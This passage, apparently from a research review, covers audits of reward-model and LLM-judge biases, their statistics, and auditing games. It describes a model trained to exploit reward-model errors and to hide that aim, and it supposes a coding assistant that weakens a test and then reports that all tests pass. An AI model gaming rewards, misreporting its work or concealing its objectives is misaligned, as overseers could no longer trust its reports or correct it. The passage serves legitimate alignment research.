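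Designed tests have measured the related problem of overconfidence. Fein and colleagues started from multiple-choice and knowledge questions and put the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the expression of uncertainty. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should give rewards in this order:

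R(C) ≥ R(C + U) ≥ R(I + U) ≥ R(I)

A reward model should score plain correct answers highest and plain incorrect answers lowest. All five reward models broke this order by significantly preferring plain incorrect answers to incorrect answers that opened with an expression of uncertainty. When only the correct answer had such an opening, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such rewards has an incentive to stop expressing uncertainty even when it is likely to be wrong.

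This seems to conflict with RewardExplainer's finding that RM-Mistral-7B favors quantified uncertainty. The studies used different reward models, but the phrasing may also matter. "I'm not entirely sure" makes a speaker sound weak, whereas "80 to 90% confidence" sounds like the result of a calculation. If reward models respond to these impressions, they could penalize honest doubt and reward a made-up percentage.

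### Agreement and help with misconduct

Wang and colleagues' pipeline found a preference for praising the user's vigilance as responsible skepticism when users wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory. The measured effect is fairly small, between 0.24 and 1.05. It may be an underestimate, because 33% of the original responses already contained such praise and the rewriter could add little to those. Encouraging users to gather evidence had a less consistent effect, raising the reward by about 2 with two rewriters and lowering it slightly with the third.

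These attributes are milder than openly agreeing that the theory is true. A response with them can sound supportive without stating anything false, so checking only for factual accuracy would not flag them. Using designed tests, Fein and colleagues also report that sycophancy persists in current reward models.

The misconduct finding came from prompts such as how to sneak into a sold-out concert. In one pair, the original response was a bare refusal. The rewriter kept the refusal but added that nervous behavior and mismatched identification tend to get people caught. Additions of this kind raised the reward by 1.87 and 1.57 with two rewriters, but by only 0.12 with the third. The rewritten response partly helps with the request it refuses, which suggests that a reward model may give credit for both a refusal and useful detail even when the two conflict.

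BiasScope describes a similar weakness in LLM judges, which it calls "action bias", a preference for detailed, actionable information even when it is dangerous. This bias raised Qwen3-8B's error rate on JudgeBench from 36.7% to 40.5%. "Moral licensing", where a responsible-sounding caveat makes unethical help look acceptable, raised it only to 37.1%. JudgeBench has no safety prompts, though, so that small increase is weak evidence of how judges handle harmful requests.

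### Writing style and answer order

Fein and colleagues report two more biases that they believe nobody had identified in reward models before. One is sensitivity to model style, meaning that reward models systematically score a response higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles a particular language model's writing. This bias could also distort audits, because every rewriter is a language model with its own style.

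The other bias concerns order. Researchers have long known that an LLM judge may favor whichever of two responses comes first. A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't have this bias in the same form, but the text it scores can contain several options. Fein and colleagues found that position mattered in both multiple-choice questions and free-form text.

They chose and measured both attributes themselves, so these results come from designed tests. They also sort biases by how simply a reward model represents them internally. Length, expressed uncertainty and position each correspond roughly to a single direction in the model's activity, which they could remove. This method did not work for sycophancy and sensitivity to style, probably because they are entangled with features that make a response good.

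### People in generated images

Reward models also score images, and developers use them to train image generators and to select the best outputs. The best-measured failures of these image reward models concern the people in the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited several widely used ones with designed tests.

First, they examined what happens when a reward model steers a generator. An image generator G turns a prompt p and a field of random noise ε into a picture. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward:

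ε* = arg max R(G(ε, p), p)

Ideally, using a reward model to improve an image would not change who is in it. With a reward model called PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a cellphone.

The second experiment used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as a doctor at work in a hospital. The experiment started with images of people from specific groups and optimized them in the same way. With the reward models ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people were labeled as showing White people afterward. With ImageReward, the label changed from female to male for more than 39% of the images originally labeled female.

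Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether the scores themselves were responsible by comparing sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest. A third scorer, VQAScore, ranked White people above Black people when the accompanying description was positive and reversed the order when it was negative. For pictures of people at work, scores also correlated with the share of US workers in the occupation who are women. A reward model can therefore push images toward the majority gender in a profession even when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

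*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a related designed test in which image reward models trained on human preferences appeared to favor more attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected than the others. The instructions for labeling its training data put less emphasis on personal taste, which may explain the difference. The face-editing software may also have produced better-looking edits for some attributes than for others, which could also explain the results.

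### What a short description leaves out

Nearly all these discoveries are attributes that a rewriter can add to a response in a few words, partly because of how the pipelines work. Wang and colleagues discouraged proposals that would need major edits. Even among the 17 candidates, the one that required the most restructuring was the hardest to test. It called for long bullets or paragraphs in place of short lines, and only 77% of the rewritten responses had the attribute, compared with more than 90% for each of the others.

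Errors of fact and reasoning often share no surface feature that an audit could describe. A reward model might overlook a wrong sign in one proof and a misread date in a history answer, and the two responses would have nothing in common except being wrong. Some of the biases BiasScope reports show the difficulty. It defines "factual error bias" as a tendency to produce or accept factual errors, which only restates the failure. Its definition of "overthinking bias" includes details of a single puzzle about pencils left over after dividing by three. Descriptions like these give a rewriter little to add to other responses. The hallucinated-details test avoided this problem because a language model could easily invent new details for each made-up event. Telling a rewriter to introduce the kind of reasoning error that a particular reward model misses is much harder, because the audit would first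 have to identify that kind of error.

Another gap concerns attributes that matter only in combination. For two attributes A and B, the interaction is the effect of adding A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent:

[R(A and B) − R(B)] − [R(A) − R(neither)]

If a confident tone raises the reward of wrong answers and lowers that of right ones, its average effect may be close to zero, and a search that measures one attribute at a time will discard it. Designed tests can measure such interactions when researchers know which ones to look for. Fein and colleagues varied correctness and uncertainty together, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found VQAScore's racial bias only because they also varied the tone of the description. When researchers don't know which interactions to look for, they would have to test every pair of attributes, and the 320 attributes that Wang and colleagues' search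 proposes for a topic form 51,040 pairs.

Failures that develop over a long task are even harder to capture. Wang and colleagues scored single replies of at most 1,024 tokens, and the answers in JudgeBench average around 450. But a coding assistant might work for several hours, weaken a test halfway through, and then report that all tests pass. Its final message may look the same as an honest one. To build a counterfactual pair, a rewriter would have to change the decision to weaken the test, but that might change every later step, and the two records would then differ in more than one attribute.

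## How often is a reported bias false, and how much is missed?

A false finding is a reported bias that the reward model doesn't have, or that isn't a fault. Recall is the share of the model's actual biases that an audit finds. Both are hard to measure for a real reward model because nobody has a complete list of its biases. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from repeated tests on new prompts, checks on the edited responses, biases they planted, and biases that other methods have found in the same model.

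### Chance findings among many candidates

A search that tries enough attributes will find some that appear to affect the reward only by chance. Wang and colleagues' search proposes 320 attributes for each topic. If none of them affected the reward and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about 16 would pass anyway. An attribute counts as a bias only if the judge also rates it negatively, which reduces the number of false findings. If an attribute affects neither the reward nor the judge's rating, its chance of passing two independent tests is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, an average of less than one false finding per 320 attributes. But the judge does rate many odd additions negatively, such as repeated words, and these need to pass only the reward test by chance. The number of false findings is probably between the two figures.

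The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests m, so that each test must reach p < α/m. The chance that at least one useless attribute passes can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds even when the tests are related, such as when two attributes mean nearly the same thing. For 320 attributes and an overall rate of 5%, each test must have a p-value below about 0.00016.

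A fresh test set helps in a different way, because selection favours attributes that happened to do well on the search prompts, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones. Fresh prompts also make the correction less severe, since it has to cover only the 17 attributes that reached the final test rather than all 6,400 that the search proposed over 20 topics.

Wang and colleagues also required agreement between rewriters. They computed a p-value for each of the three rewriters and doubled the second smallest, so that one rewriter's faulty edits couldn't produce a positive result on their own. They then multiplied by 17, the number of candidates, and required the result to be below 0.01 for both the reward and the judge. In effect, at least two rewriters had to have p-values below about 0.0003 on each test. Ten of the 17 candidates passed both tests, and chance is a poor explanation for any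 of them. The other seven failed as follows.

| Candidate | Corrected p, reward | Corrected p, judge | Side that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on assumptions in code documentation | 0.074 | 0.094 | Both |
| A claim to have run a search | 0.021 | 1.0 | Both |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | 0.57 | below 0.001 | Reward |
| Long bullets or paragraphs | 0.088 | below 0.001 | Reward |
| "Hope this helps!" | below 0.001 | 1.0 | Judge |
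| What would change its view | below 0.001 | 0.50 | Judge |
| A silent version of each idea | below 0.001 | 1.0 | Judge |

All seven had passed the earlier validation stage, so an auditor who stopped there would have reported them as biases. Their failure in the later test doesn't show that seven of the 17 were false, only that the evidence was too weak for a very strict standard. For the bias involving claims to have run a search, the second-smallest p-value on the reward side was about 0.0006 before correction, which would be convincing in most single experiments.

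The test can also miss effects large enough to matter. Many of the measured reward effects have a 95% interval of about ±0.3, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. A p-value of 0.0003 requires an effect of about 3.4 standard errors, or 0.5 points of reward. The test would therefore miss a real bias of exactly that size about half the time, even though a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring response a predicted 62% chance of winning.

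The failures on the judge's side differ. For "Hope this helps!", the judge win rate was 50% for every rewriter, with intervals from 44% to 56%, which rules out a strong dislike but not a slight one. For the sentence on what would change the assistant's view, the judge preferred 59% of the versions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 33% of those written by Grok 4.1 Fast, so that sentence may improve a response or worsen it depending on the wording.

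### When an edit changes more than the attribute

A result can replicate on any number of new prompts and still be false if the edits make the same unwanted change each time. Wang and colleagues checked their edits in several ways and found that they nearly always added the attribute, though less reliably for long bullets. An edit that fails to add the attribute pulls the average effect toward zero, so these failures mostly cause biases to be missed.

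A reported bias may be false if the rewriter changed something besides the intended attribute. GPT-5 mini graded each pair from 1 to 10 on how well the rewriter avoided other changes, and between 95% and 99% of pairs scored 9 or 10, depending on the rewriter. In another check, a language model saw only the two responses and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. A second model rated 93% of the 255 guesses as essentially right. These results make large unintended changes unlikely, but small ones are harder to rule out because a grader may overlook a corrected comma that the reward model responds to. GPT-5 mini also graded some of its own edits, which makes its scores less reassuring.

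The three rewriters agreed only moderately on individual responses. When two of them added the same attribute to the same response, the resulting changes in reward had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53, so one rewriter's result predicts only about a quarter of the variation in another's. This kind of reward model gives identical text the same score, so the rest of the variation must come from how each rewriter worded its edit. The averages differ less between rewriters, at least for some attributes. The three rewriters produced almost the same distribution of reward changes for triple spaces, but detectably different distributions for the claim to learn continuously, which can be worded more freely.

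Some of the published pairs differ in more than the attribute being tested. One user asked whether the video game Baldur's Gate 3 now let PlayStation 5 and PC players play together. In the original response, the assistant said it couldn't verify this. The rewriter was supposed to add a quotation from an official source, but it attributed the assistant's statement to the game's developer, which also removed the assistant's refusal. The change in reward for that pair reflects both the false quotation and the missing refusal.

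A more general difficulty is that an edit can also add length. On prompts about conspiracy theories, one original response was "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health support took it from five words to 18. The reward model may be rewarding this advice, or it may reward almost any polite sentence added to such a curt refusal. A control edit that adds a neutral sentence of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

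Reber and colleagues' double rewrite, RATE, removes side effects that occur whichever way the text is edited. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 for typos and 0.2 for a cheerful tone, and the rewriter corrects typos in every rewrite.

| Text | Typos | Cheerful tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, which adds the tone | No | Yes | 2.3 |
| Second rewrite, which removes the tone | No | No | 2.5 |

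Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 2.3 − 2.0 = +0.3, so the model appears to reward cheerfulness. If the model actually dislikes cheerfulness, an audit based on this comparison would report the opposite of its true bias. RATE compares the two rewrites and gets 2.3 − 2.5 = −0.2, which is correct in that case.

The correction depends on the two assumptions given earlier, that side effects are the same in both directions of editing and that they simply add to the attribute's own effect. The mental health sentence breaks the first assumption if length counts as a side effect, because adding the sentence lengthens the response and removing it shortens it. RATE's estimate would then still combine the effect of the advice with the effect of the added length. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model penalizes typos more heavily in a formal answer than in a casual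 one. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect edits can sometimes give a correct result.

Their method also suggests a simple check for any audit. If edits changed only the attribute, adding it and then removing it should restore the original rewards. Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment on responses from HH-RLHF, and the rewards shifted noticeably. An auditor can run the same check on a small sample before deciding whether to rewrite every response a second time.

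Reber and colleagues also separate the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. The two effects can differ considerably. Wang and colleagues mostly measure the effect of adding an attribute, so their bias strengths don't measure how much reward a response would lose if someone removed an attribute it naturally had.

### Whether the judge is right to object

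Even when an effect is real and the edits are clean, the attribute can be acceptable. Two of the ten confirmed biases in Wang and colleagues' audit sound like things a developer might ask for. One is a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, and the other is a checklist for reporting misconduct to the platform or the police. The judge disfavored both, and both remained after manual review. The prompts help show whether these attributes are faults.

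The description of the first attribute begins with a sensible condition, "If the topic is causing distress". The rewriter included this condition in the sentence it added to responses, but it added the sentence whether or not the user seemed distressed. One user asked for honest confirmation that a shadow government had stolen an election. The original response explained that no credible evidence supported this, and the rewriter added the suggestion about professional help. Nothing in the question indicates distress, so the addition treats a political belief as a symptom, and rewarding it here looks like a fault. If the user had written that they were too frightened to leave the house, the same sentence might be the most useful part of the reply.

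The finding is therefore too broad for mental health advice in general. An auditor could sort the prompts by whether the user shows signs of distress and measure the reward and the judge win rate for each group. If the judge favored the suggestion in one group and disfavored it in the other, while the reward model favored it equally in both, the fault would be that the reward model does not account for the user's distress.

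The reporting checklist is easier to call a fault, given the prompts used. Users in this topic ask how to cheat on a timed test or how to exaggerate their skills on a résumé. These users are planning the misconduct themselves, so the checklist mostly tells them how to report themselves. The topic also includes some innocent questions, such as whether public libraries offer free film streaming, where steps for contacting the police make no sense. The prompts don't test cases where a checklist could be excellent advice, such as when someone has discovered a colleague's fraud. The measured effect is also rather uncertain. With the third rewriter it was 0.58 ± 0.76, a range that includes zero.

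The judge may have been right in both cases, because it was comparing responses to particular prompts, which the short description leaves out. Measuring how often people agree with such judges requires human ratings. A developer can rely less on one judge's taste by writing down in advance what the assistant should do in each kind of situation and giving the judge those instructions.

### Accepting any rise in errors

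BiasScope uses questions with correct answers, so its results don't depend on taste, but it doesn't rule out chance. Lai and colleagues accept an attribute as a bias if it raises the judge's error rate at all on their 620 test pairs, which can easily happen even when the attribute has no systematic effect. Suppose rewriting the wrong answers changes the judge's verdict on 60 pairs, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The error rate then rises about 45% of the time, falls about 45% of the time and stays the same in the remaining 10%. Out of 20 such attributes, about nine would be accepted as biases.

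Twelve of the 14 biases reported for Qwen3-8B raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points. In the example with 60 changed verdicts, a rise of about two points would pass a conventional 5% test, so most of these effects are probably not just luck. The other two are doubtful. "Stereotype bias" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.5%, and "moral licensing" raised it to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unmodified pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round. The loop would have rejected moral licensing if it had proposed it in the third round, when the error rate on the unmodified pairs was 37.1%.

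Lai and colleagues use the same 620 pairs to accept biases and to measure their effects. Before averaging, they drop candidates that happened to lower the error rate, so the reported average increase of 6.9 points is somewhat too high. Measuring the effects on a second set of pairs that the loop never used would correct this.

The rule also assumes that rewriting alone doesn't change the judges' error rate. The teacher is a much larger model than the judges, and its rewriting may make wrong answers more convincing with or without the named bias. In that case almost every candidate would pass. The two tiny increases are evidence against this, since the same teacher rewrote those answers too. A direct test would have the teacher rephrase the wrong answers without adding any bias and use the resulting error rate as the baseline.

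In Lai and colleagues' controls, described earlier, wrong answers that the teacher accidentally corrected could account for only about two points of the increase in errors. That is well below most of the increases for Qwen3-8B, but more than enough to explain the two doubtful ones.

Length is a larger concern, since cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length removed most of the increase in error rates on RewardBench. Rewriting answers only to make them longer raised error rates to 58.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 65.7% for Mistral-7B, more than adding a mix of biases did. Many of the separately named biases could therefore partly reflect a single preference for longer answers.

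### Planting biases to measure recall

To measure recall, researchers can plant a bias and see whether the audit finds it. Wang and colleagues planted three, all easy to detect with simple text matching. They were an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used one reward model R in place of both scorers and changed its output by a fixed amount b whenever a response had the attribute:

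R₁(x, y) = R(x, y) + b · A(y) + noise

R₂(x, y) = R(x, y) − b · A(y) + noise

The first scorer then scores the attribute higher than R does, and the second scores it lower. The noise stands for the effects of everything else in the response. Wang and colleagues checked whether the proposing model, after reading the scored responses, suggested the planted attribute.

Success depended heavily on how often the attribute appeared in those responses. It was highest when a fair share had the attribute and a fair share did not. This makes sense because the proposing model compares several responses to one prompt. If a share f of responses has the attribute, the chance that a group of k responses includes both kinds is

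1 − fᵏ − (1 − f)ᵏ

When half of all responses have an attribute, a group of five has about a 94% chance of containing both a response with it and one without it. The chance is only about 10% when 2% of responses have the attribute. It is also about 10% when 98% have it, because few groups then include a response without it for comparison.

The general pattern in these results is believable, but each point comes from only ten trials, which is too few to establish the exact rates. If an attribute is proposed in five of the ten, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

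More surprisingly, the proposing model often named the affirmative opening even when the planted signal was very weak compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it doesn't propose only features that separate high scores from low ones. It may mention some features just because they stand out. This helps recall for a familiar pattern like "Certainly", since later experiments can test which suggestions affect the reward. The three planted attributes may also be unusually easy to think of, so recall might be much lower for an obscure preference.

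Wang and colleagues tested only the pipeline's first step in this experiment, although the ICML abstract presents it as validating the pipeline's recall. In the full pipeline, a planted bias that the proposing model names still has to survive five rounds of selection, validation and the final test. But the full search can also reach attributes that the first step can't. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses that Wang and colleagues checked. The search probably reached these by varying earlier suggestions, a step that the planted-bias experiment did not include. The experiment may therefore overstate the full pipeline's recall for some biases and understate it for others.

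### Thirteen topics without a finding

Wang and colleagues' search found biases in seven of its 20 topics. They conclude that they probably haven't exhausted the search space, but probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases either. In their separate comparison of search depths, six topics produced results, all of them among those seven. The pipeline seems to consistently find nothing in the other 13, though the reward model may still have biases there.

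Wang and colleagues' follow-up on triple spaces shows that the search does miss biases. The search reported none for requests that look suspicious but are benign, moral dilemmas or medical questions, yet triple spaces raised the reward on these topics by 1.43, 1.30 and 1.09, respectively. They also raised it on two more of the 13 topics, by 0.82 on creative writing and 0.41 on questions from users with a misconception. Wang and colleagues report only the reward for these topics, not how often the judge rejected the spacing. But the judge almost always rejected it on political prompts, and it is hard to see why medical advice would be different, so these are almost certainly misses.

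An auditor can reduce misses of this kind with little extra work by testing every confirmed bias on all the other topics, as Wang and colleagues did for this one. This won't catch a bias that the search failed to find on any topic.

For example, Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, preferred plainly stated wrong answers to hedged ones. None of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidates describes this preference. Wang and colleagues' topics include high-school mathematics but not the multiple-choice and knowledge questions that Fein and colleagues used, so their search may have had little chance of finding it. Fein and colleagues also tested two other Skywork models from the same training pipeline, built on different base models. Designed tests like these can serve as a partial answer key for an automated audit, but only for biases someone has already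 thought of.

The judge also causes misses. A preference counts as a bias only if the judge disfavors the attribute, so the pipeline can't report a bad preference that the reward model and the judge share. In the formatting tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred all six patterns measured, including bold text and an affirmative tone. If the pipeline had used a judge like that, it could not have reported most of those preferences. Using several judges from different developers would help only where their preferences differ.

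### Estimating what nobody has proposed

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use capture–recapture to estimate what is missed when language models propose criteria for explaining human preferences. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. If nearly every animal they catch is already marked, few are left to find. Using 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, mathematics, journalism and software, the researchers run several discovery methods in rounds and estimate how much the criteria they never found would have improved predictions of people's choices.

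Write G for the improvement in prediction from the last round and μ for the probability that the next proposal is one that has never come up before. They estimate μ as the share of the last round's proposals that were new. The value of everything still missing is then at most

G · μ / (1 − μ) + s · v

The first term is what further rounds would add if each gained μ times as much as the round before. If the last round improved accuracy by one point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the term is 1 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 points. The second term allows for s rare but important criteria, each worth up to v, because the first term assumes that the search finds the most noticeable criteria first.

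A similar estimate for an automated audit would show a developer whether the search was still producing new ideas when it ended. BiasScope does a rough version of this by stopping when a round adds nothing. But the estimate covers only what the same search would eventually propose. Lai and colleagues found 29 biases in LLaMA-3.1-8B with one teacher and nine with another, so a search can stop producing new ideas long before it has found all the biases. Wang and colleagues' triple-space finding began with a single typo, which suggests that the estimate should allow generously for rare but important discoveries.

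When Spangher and colleagues use a language model to mark which texts meet each criterion, they also include artificial criteria whose values they already know, such as the number of question marks in a sentence. If the model gets these wrong, they score the prompts in that batch again. An audit could use the same check wherever a language model decides whether a response has an attribute. The check would catch careless measurement, which can create false findings and hide real ones, but it wouldn't reveal an attribute that nobody had proposed.

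Some preferences may be hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared the best of their written criteria and programs with a model trained directly on the texts and people's choices. The criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The trained model, which is essentially a reward model, had therefore learned something that the descriptions left out. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this remainder is tacit knowledge in the philosophical sense, and it isn't necessarily a fault. But if part of what a reward model has learned can't be described, an audit that reports only describable attributes will miss any biases in that part.

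### Language models tend to seek confirmation

Recall also depends on how well language models choose their next test. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tests only triples that fit the guess, such as 10, 12 and 14, will get a yes every time without learning that the guess is too narrow. Testing 1, 5 and 20 would reveal the mistake, because that triple doesn't fit the guess but still gets a yes.

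*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) gave eleven language models a version of this task with various hidden rules. Each model stated a guess, proposed a triple, learned whether it fitted the rule, and repeated this for up to 45 turns. With the basic instructions, every model proposed more triples that agreed with its guess than went against it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 opposing triples for each agreeing one. Models that proposed a higher proportion of opposing triples tended to find the rule more often.

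Telling the model to build a triple opposite to the previous one in some respect helped, as did asking it to discover two complementary rules at once. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These figures match the average for the six models that reason at length before answering. The effect on the other models was mixed, and asking for two rules lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate without reasoning from 23% to 13%. Reasoning at length also improved success without making the models propose more opposing triples, so confirmation bias is only part of what makes the task hard.

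An audit's structure gives some protection against this habit. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, the language model proposes attributes, but a fixed procedure tests them and discards many. Adding an attribute and measuring the reward tests a case that fits the guess, but the result can still disprove the guess, as it did when typos lowered the reward. Jhaveri and colleagues make the same point about their task, where a triple that fits the guess can disprove it if the guess is broader than the true rule.

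Testing a guess only on responses that fit it is a much weaker check when the guess is too narrow, as it was with the invented quotations. Every quotation that raised the reward fitted the description "adds an uncited official quotation", so testing more quotations could not have shown that the preference was broader. Wang and colleagues discovered the broader preference only when they wrote by hand an attribute that asked for false details of any kind. The search could include such a check by prompting a language model for responses that lack the attribute but should earn the same extra reward if the description is too narrow. This check will matter more if auditors let AI agents design their own experiments, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the future, because an agent that tests a description only on responses that fit it could keep running tests that the description is bound to pass.

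## How do automated audits compare with manual inspection?

No published study appears to have given human auditors and an automated pipeline the same reward model and compared the biases they found. The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams or AI agents try to find it. In the most relevant game, both people and agents have investigated a chat assistant with a planted habit of exploiting errors in reward models. But an auditor can ask an assistant why it behaves as it does, and the assistant may have learned to hide the reason. A scalar reward model only returns a score for any text it is given, so auditors can't question it but also don't have to account for concealment.

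### Four human teams and 52 invented errors

The game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study. The researchers made up 52 reward model errors, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even if it doesn't belong there, and penalizing advice to see a doctor. A language model then wrote documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that presented the errors as real.

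Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the five it had never practiced, as well as new ones described in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. Further training taught it to hide this aim when questioned.

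Four teams that knew none of this spent about a day looking for anything concerning in the model. Under the plan, they then had up to two more days to explain one odd behavior, which was ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself. A report counted as correct if it traced the behavior to the invented errors and listed more than 90% of them. The hard part was discovering that the model knew about the errors, and the table shows how long each team took to do so.

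| What the team could use | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Solved |
| Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Solved |
| Weights, training data | 6 | 10 | Solved |
| Conversations with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | Not solved |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in every 10,000 texts in the pretraining data they received. The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and checked which sparse-autoencoder features activated. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, which led the researcher to the documents.

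The team without sparse autoencoders used prefilling, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Their prefill imitated a private scratchpad in which the model planned what not to mention. They sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed references to reward models and to a fictional Oxford study, which gave them terms to search for in the data. Before running that search, they found a document by looking up a fictional person's name. This worked only because language models tend to reuse a few invented names.

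The team without access to the training data identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each odd behavior. The training data would often have ruled this out, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviors.

People also followed false leads. Two teams investigated why the model treated the year as 2025, a side effect of the invented documents. Some auditors looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting into its answers.

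The results suggest that access to the training data matters more than time, but they are much weaker evidence of how good people are at auditing in general. The teams differed in size and background, and the two that used sparse autoencoders had started as one team, which Marks and colleagues split because one member solved the game so quickly. Even if the three successes were a fair sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The training data also included documents that explicitly described the secret. A preference dataset won't include such a document, even if annotators chose an unsafe answer over a refusal in hundreds of its pairs.

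### Agents on the same game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer, but an agent can start over as often as researchers like. Anthropic researchers therefore built an agent to play this game (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools.

The agent solved the game in 13% of single runs. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis, much as the language models did in Jhaveri and colleagues' number-rule experiment. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

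If runs succeed independently, the chance that at least one of n runs solves the game is

1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ

The chance that at least one independent run succeeds is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If the outer agent had more than four runs, pooling them gained less than independent attempts could. The runs may all miss the same things, or the outer agent may fail to recognize a correct answer among many wrong ones.

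All three human teams with data access solved the game, so people appear to have done better than the agent, but with only three teams the difference could be luck. The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate on an unfamiliar problem could be lower, although they took steps to avoid tuning it too closely to the game. They also report that it sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of its progress during a long investigation.

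They built two other agents for narrower jobs. One writes a test for a behavior that a researcher has described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviors. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person then had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced. The agents did best when someone had already said what to look for, and checking for a known problem is the easier part of auditing a reward model.

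### A copy that reveals less

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of the model by training Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents and then using direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning. The replica also exploited reward model errors it had not been trained to exploit, and it concealed its objective better than the original did.

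They tried two methods that had worked on Marks and colleagues' original model. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. The original revealed information about the invented errors in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. Even the lower rate is enough to find that information if a program can draw hundreds of samples, and at 11.4%, twenty samples have a 91% chance of including at least one that reveals it. On the copy, both rates fell to nearly zero.

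An automated interrogator also got almost nothing from the model, even when it was given the errors in advance. That isn't surprising, because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model to resist the same interrogator. The failure of the two sampling tricks is more informative, since the training had not included them.

Inspecting the model's internals was more promising. One of the 20 most active sparse-autoencoder features responded when the model inserted a country's population, added a needless decimal place or recommended a film. It also responded to the invented documents. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor reading the list might well have overlooked it. No human team played the auditing game with this copy, so nobody knows whether the feature would have helped.

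Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further by comparing the copy with the Llama model it came from. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For token v after text x, Diff Mining calculates

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original model

It does this at many positions in ordinary web text. It lists the tokens whose logits rose the most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and 100 tokens per list.

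The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 errors. Versions of "AI" ranked first through fourth, "Kotlin" fifth and "chocolate" eighth, followed by the names of several chemical elements. The results depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text produced color words, which match an invented preference for naming colors in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems revealed an error about writing probabilities as odds.

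This result isn't directly comparable with that of the human team, which found fewer than 15% of the behaviors in more than 70 hours. That team worked on a different model and didn't have the original to compare it with. It also had to describe the behaviors, whereas Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list they already had. An auditor who sees the token "Kotlin" knows to look at code in that programming language, but not that the invented error concerns variables that may be empty, so someone still has to form a hypothesis and test it.

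Diff Mining doesn't apply directly to a scalar reward model, which produces one score and no next-token logits. A developer could use it to compare a policy before and after training against a reward model. That would show some of what the policy learned from the reward model, but only after the developer had run the training.

### What an average can hide

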